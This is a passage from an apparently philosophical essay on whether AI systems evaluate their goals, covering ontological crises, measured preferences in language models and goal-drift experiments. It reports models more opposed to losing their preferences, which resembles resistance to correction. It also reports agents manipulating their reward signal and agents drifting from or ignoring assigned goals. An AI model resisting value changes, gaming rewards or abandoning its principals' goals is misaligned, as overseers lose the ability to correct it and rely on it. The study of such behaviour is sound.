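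Aha cites a formal model of the process by Michael Cox:

β(*s*, *g*) → *g*′

Here *s* is the present situation, *g* is the present goal and *g*′ is the program's next goal. The function β produces a new goal but not a new β.

Aha introduces the subject with the stormtrooper in the 2015 film *The Force Awakens*, who sees something horrific and changes sides. The underwater vehicle's change of goal is more modest. It frees itself because it can't map the sea bed while trapped, then resumes mapping. To resemble the stormtrooper, it would have to decide that it should not be mapping for the people who use it at all. Goal-driven autonomy therefore shows a program evaluating goals, but by a standard that it either receives or learns from a measure of success it does not evaluate.

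### When the world no longer contains what the goal mentions

A program may also have to reconsider its goal because it has learned something about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model of what exists. To preserve its goal, the agent first has to work out what the goal now means.

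He works through a small example. A robot believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. Its utility function gives a number to each of the four old places, so it has to match the new places with the old ones.

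De Blanc looks for the match that makes the two models as interchangeable as possible. A good match lets the robot translate its position into the old model, predict there what a step will do, translate the answer back, and be nearly right. It should also work in the other direction, and both models should predict much the same observations. His program tried ten random starting points and improved each one by small changes. The best result was roughly this:

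| New place, from the left | Matching old place | Utility carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The robot therefore goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But suppose its goal had been to stand at the third of the four places. The same match gives the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the new third place about 0.5, so the robot would go to the fourth. This is correct if the programmers wanted it one step from the right-hand end, but wrong if they wanted it at the third door from the left. The method matches places by how they fit into the corridor and doesn't consider why anyone wanted the robot there.

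This changes the description of an end, but the robot has not evaluated whether standing in corridors is worthwhile. Aristotle's doctor would have had an easier time, because if he had learned that there was no such thing as an even state of the body, he could have asked what else makes people well. The robot has only one goal, so it has no other basis for judging which new description is best.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The goal could instead be defined by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because the agent's senses stay the same when its theory changes. He rejects this because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an agent may learn to manipulate its reward signal.

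### What language models say they prefer

Language models learn from large amounts of text and then from further training as assistants. Nobody writes a utility function into them, but in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models answer as if they had one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Then they asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, repeating each question and swapping the order of the options.

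Models do not always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*. The predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is a standard function that turns the result into a probability. If the parrot has an average of 1.0, the property right has 0.4, and each has a *σ*² of 0.5, the fraction is 0.6 and the model should choose the parrot about 73 per cent of the time.

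These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one that cost the dean's candidate $60. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

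Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models about futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to losing their strong preferences. This resembles goal preservation, but the evidence is limited to the models' answers to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

Preferences can also be consistent without having been examined. The candidate with three job offers could have ranked them consistently and never thought about whether titles matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend to have similar preferences, and suggest this is because the models learned from much the same text. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training had not covered.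 Both the original preferences and the later change seem to come from training.

Other researchers have found that a model's stated values depend heavily on how one asks about them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the cultural preferences that models express, partly by having them judge cover letters. The results varied with whether the models compared letters or rated them one at a time, and with whether the rating scale had four, five or six points. Trivial changes to the role a model was told to play could also affect the results.

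Asking the models to give their reasoning also changed the ratings. This is some evidence that reasoning affects the values a model states, but adding a point to the scale also changed the ratings, and that is not a reason to change one's mind. Prompting caused all of these changes. To show that a model had evaluated its values, researchers would need to find that good arguments changed its stated values more than bad arguments of the same length and tone.

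Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model says that someone would pay £20 for a lamp and £12 for a mug, it should also say that they would pay £8 to exchange the mug for the lamp. The answers did not fit any single utility function well. Mazeika and colleagues asked about the models' own preferences, and only which of two outcomes was better, so the two findings are compatible. The inconsistency is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to learn a person's ends, as in an assistance game, by asking a language model to put numbers on them.

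### Whether stated preferences affect what models do

A person who cares about famine relief may work harder if their fee goes to it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a similar effect in seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the preference test, using outcomes such as saving a number of lives in a particular country. The utilities they calculated predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking.

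They then had each model write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. In one version this was an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other it was one the model had ranked low. Three other language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promise. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

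| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is close to chance, although it comes from 8,400 pairs. An appeal to do well improved the models' work and a harmful cause made it worse, so they could clearly do better or worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent stated preferences are not evidence that they motivate it or affect what it does elsewhere.

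I think this is a good reason to doubt that the rankings are ends in the sense of things a model acts for, but it doesn't show that the models have no ends. A conscientious translator may work equally hard for a cat shelter and a dog shelter, even if she prefers cats. And the models did worse work for harmful causes, so the cause sometimes affected their work. The most likely explanation is their training, since Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

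### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Language models increasingly work as agents, taking many actions in a row towards a goal someone has given them. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models from 2024 would keep to such a goal. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start, set the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over thirty rounds, the model received news and emails that favoured the other goal, though none contained a direct instruction to switch.

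The researchers measured the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal, both with and without this pressure. The drift score was the drop in this share, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to make profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A more forceful prompt, with the words "your one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting.

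The models may have been repeating their earlier behavior rather than listening to the investors and changing their minds, as people sometimes rightly do. Another of the experiments suggests this simpler explanation. Arike and colleagues told the models to pursue one goal temporarily, such as making the fund large enough, and then return to the main goal of cutting emissions. The longer the first stage lasted, the more the models went on as before when it was over. The researchers found that this drift went together with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the record. The models look a little like Schmidtz's Kate, who took up surgery as a means to having a career and came to care about it for itself, but her devotion did not come from copying what she had done before.

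In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models. Under the original kind of pressure, all the models from 2025 kept to their goal, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had them continue from the record of a run in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in this test. In a related test, many models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones.

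In another test, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profits for fifteen rounds, then edited its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version that reasons at length before acting usually switched. Extended reasoning seems to have changed which goal the model acted on, perhaps by helping it notice the change in the prompt. Noticing a new goal is different from judging whether cutting emissions is a better goal than making money. In all these tests, the prompt or the record in front of the model caused the behavior, and differences between models probably reflect their training.

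Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room, where they told models to see insured patients first. Messages from the administration put pressure on the models, as did the deaths of critically ill patients, who had a one in five chance of dying in each round. The drift score can't distinguish a model that has lost track of its instructions from one that has concluded, for good reason, that they are wrong. Either model's score would rise by the same amount if it moved a dying man without insurance to the front of the queue.

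### What Anthropic intends for Claude

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, its family of language models, setting out the values and character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine these values and endorse them as its own. It invites Claude to question anything in the document and says it wants to know if Claude disagrees after real reflection. The aim is what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which Doyle described in 1988 as a state in which all of an agent's attitudes and principles are in harmony.

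Anthropic also wants Claude never to do a few things, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, however persuasive the argument for doing them. During the present period of AI development, it also wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or retrain it, even if Claude is not convinced by Anthropic's reasons. Claude may criticise these commitments, but Anthropic wants it to keep following them. The second commitment is the opposite of goal preservation, because it means letting others change a system's values.

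These are the developer's intentions, and publishing them is no evidence that Claude has examined anything. Anthropic says that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so it does not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right. Upbringing also affects what people endorse. Ruth's parents influenced what she endorsed when they read out the marks at dinner, but she could still find reasons to think they were wrong about winning. To know whether Claude can do something similar, researchers would have to test whether it rejects a value it learned in training when there are good reasons to, and keeps the value when the reasons for rejecting it are bad.
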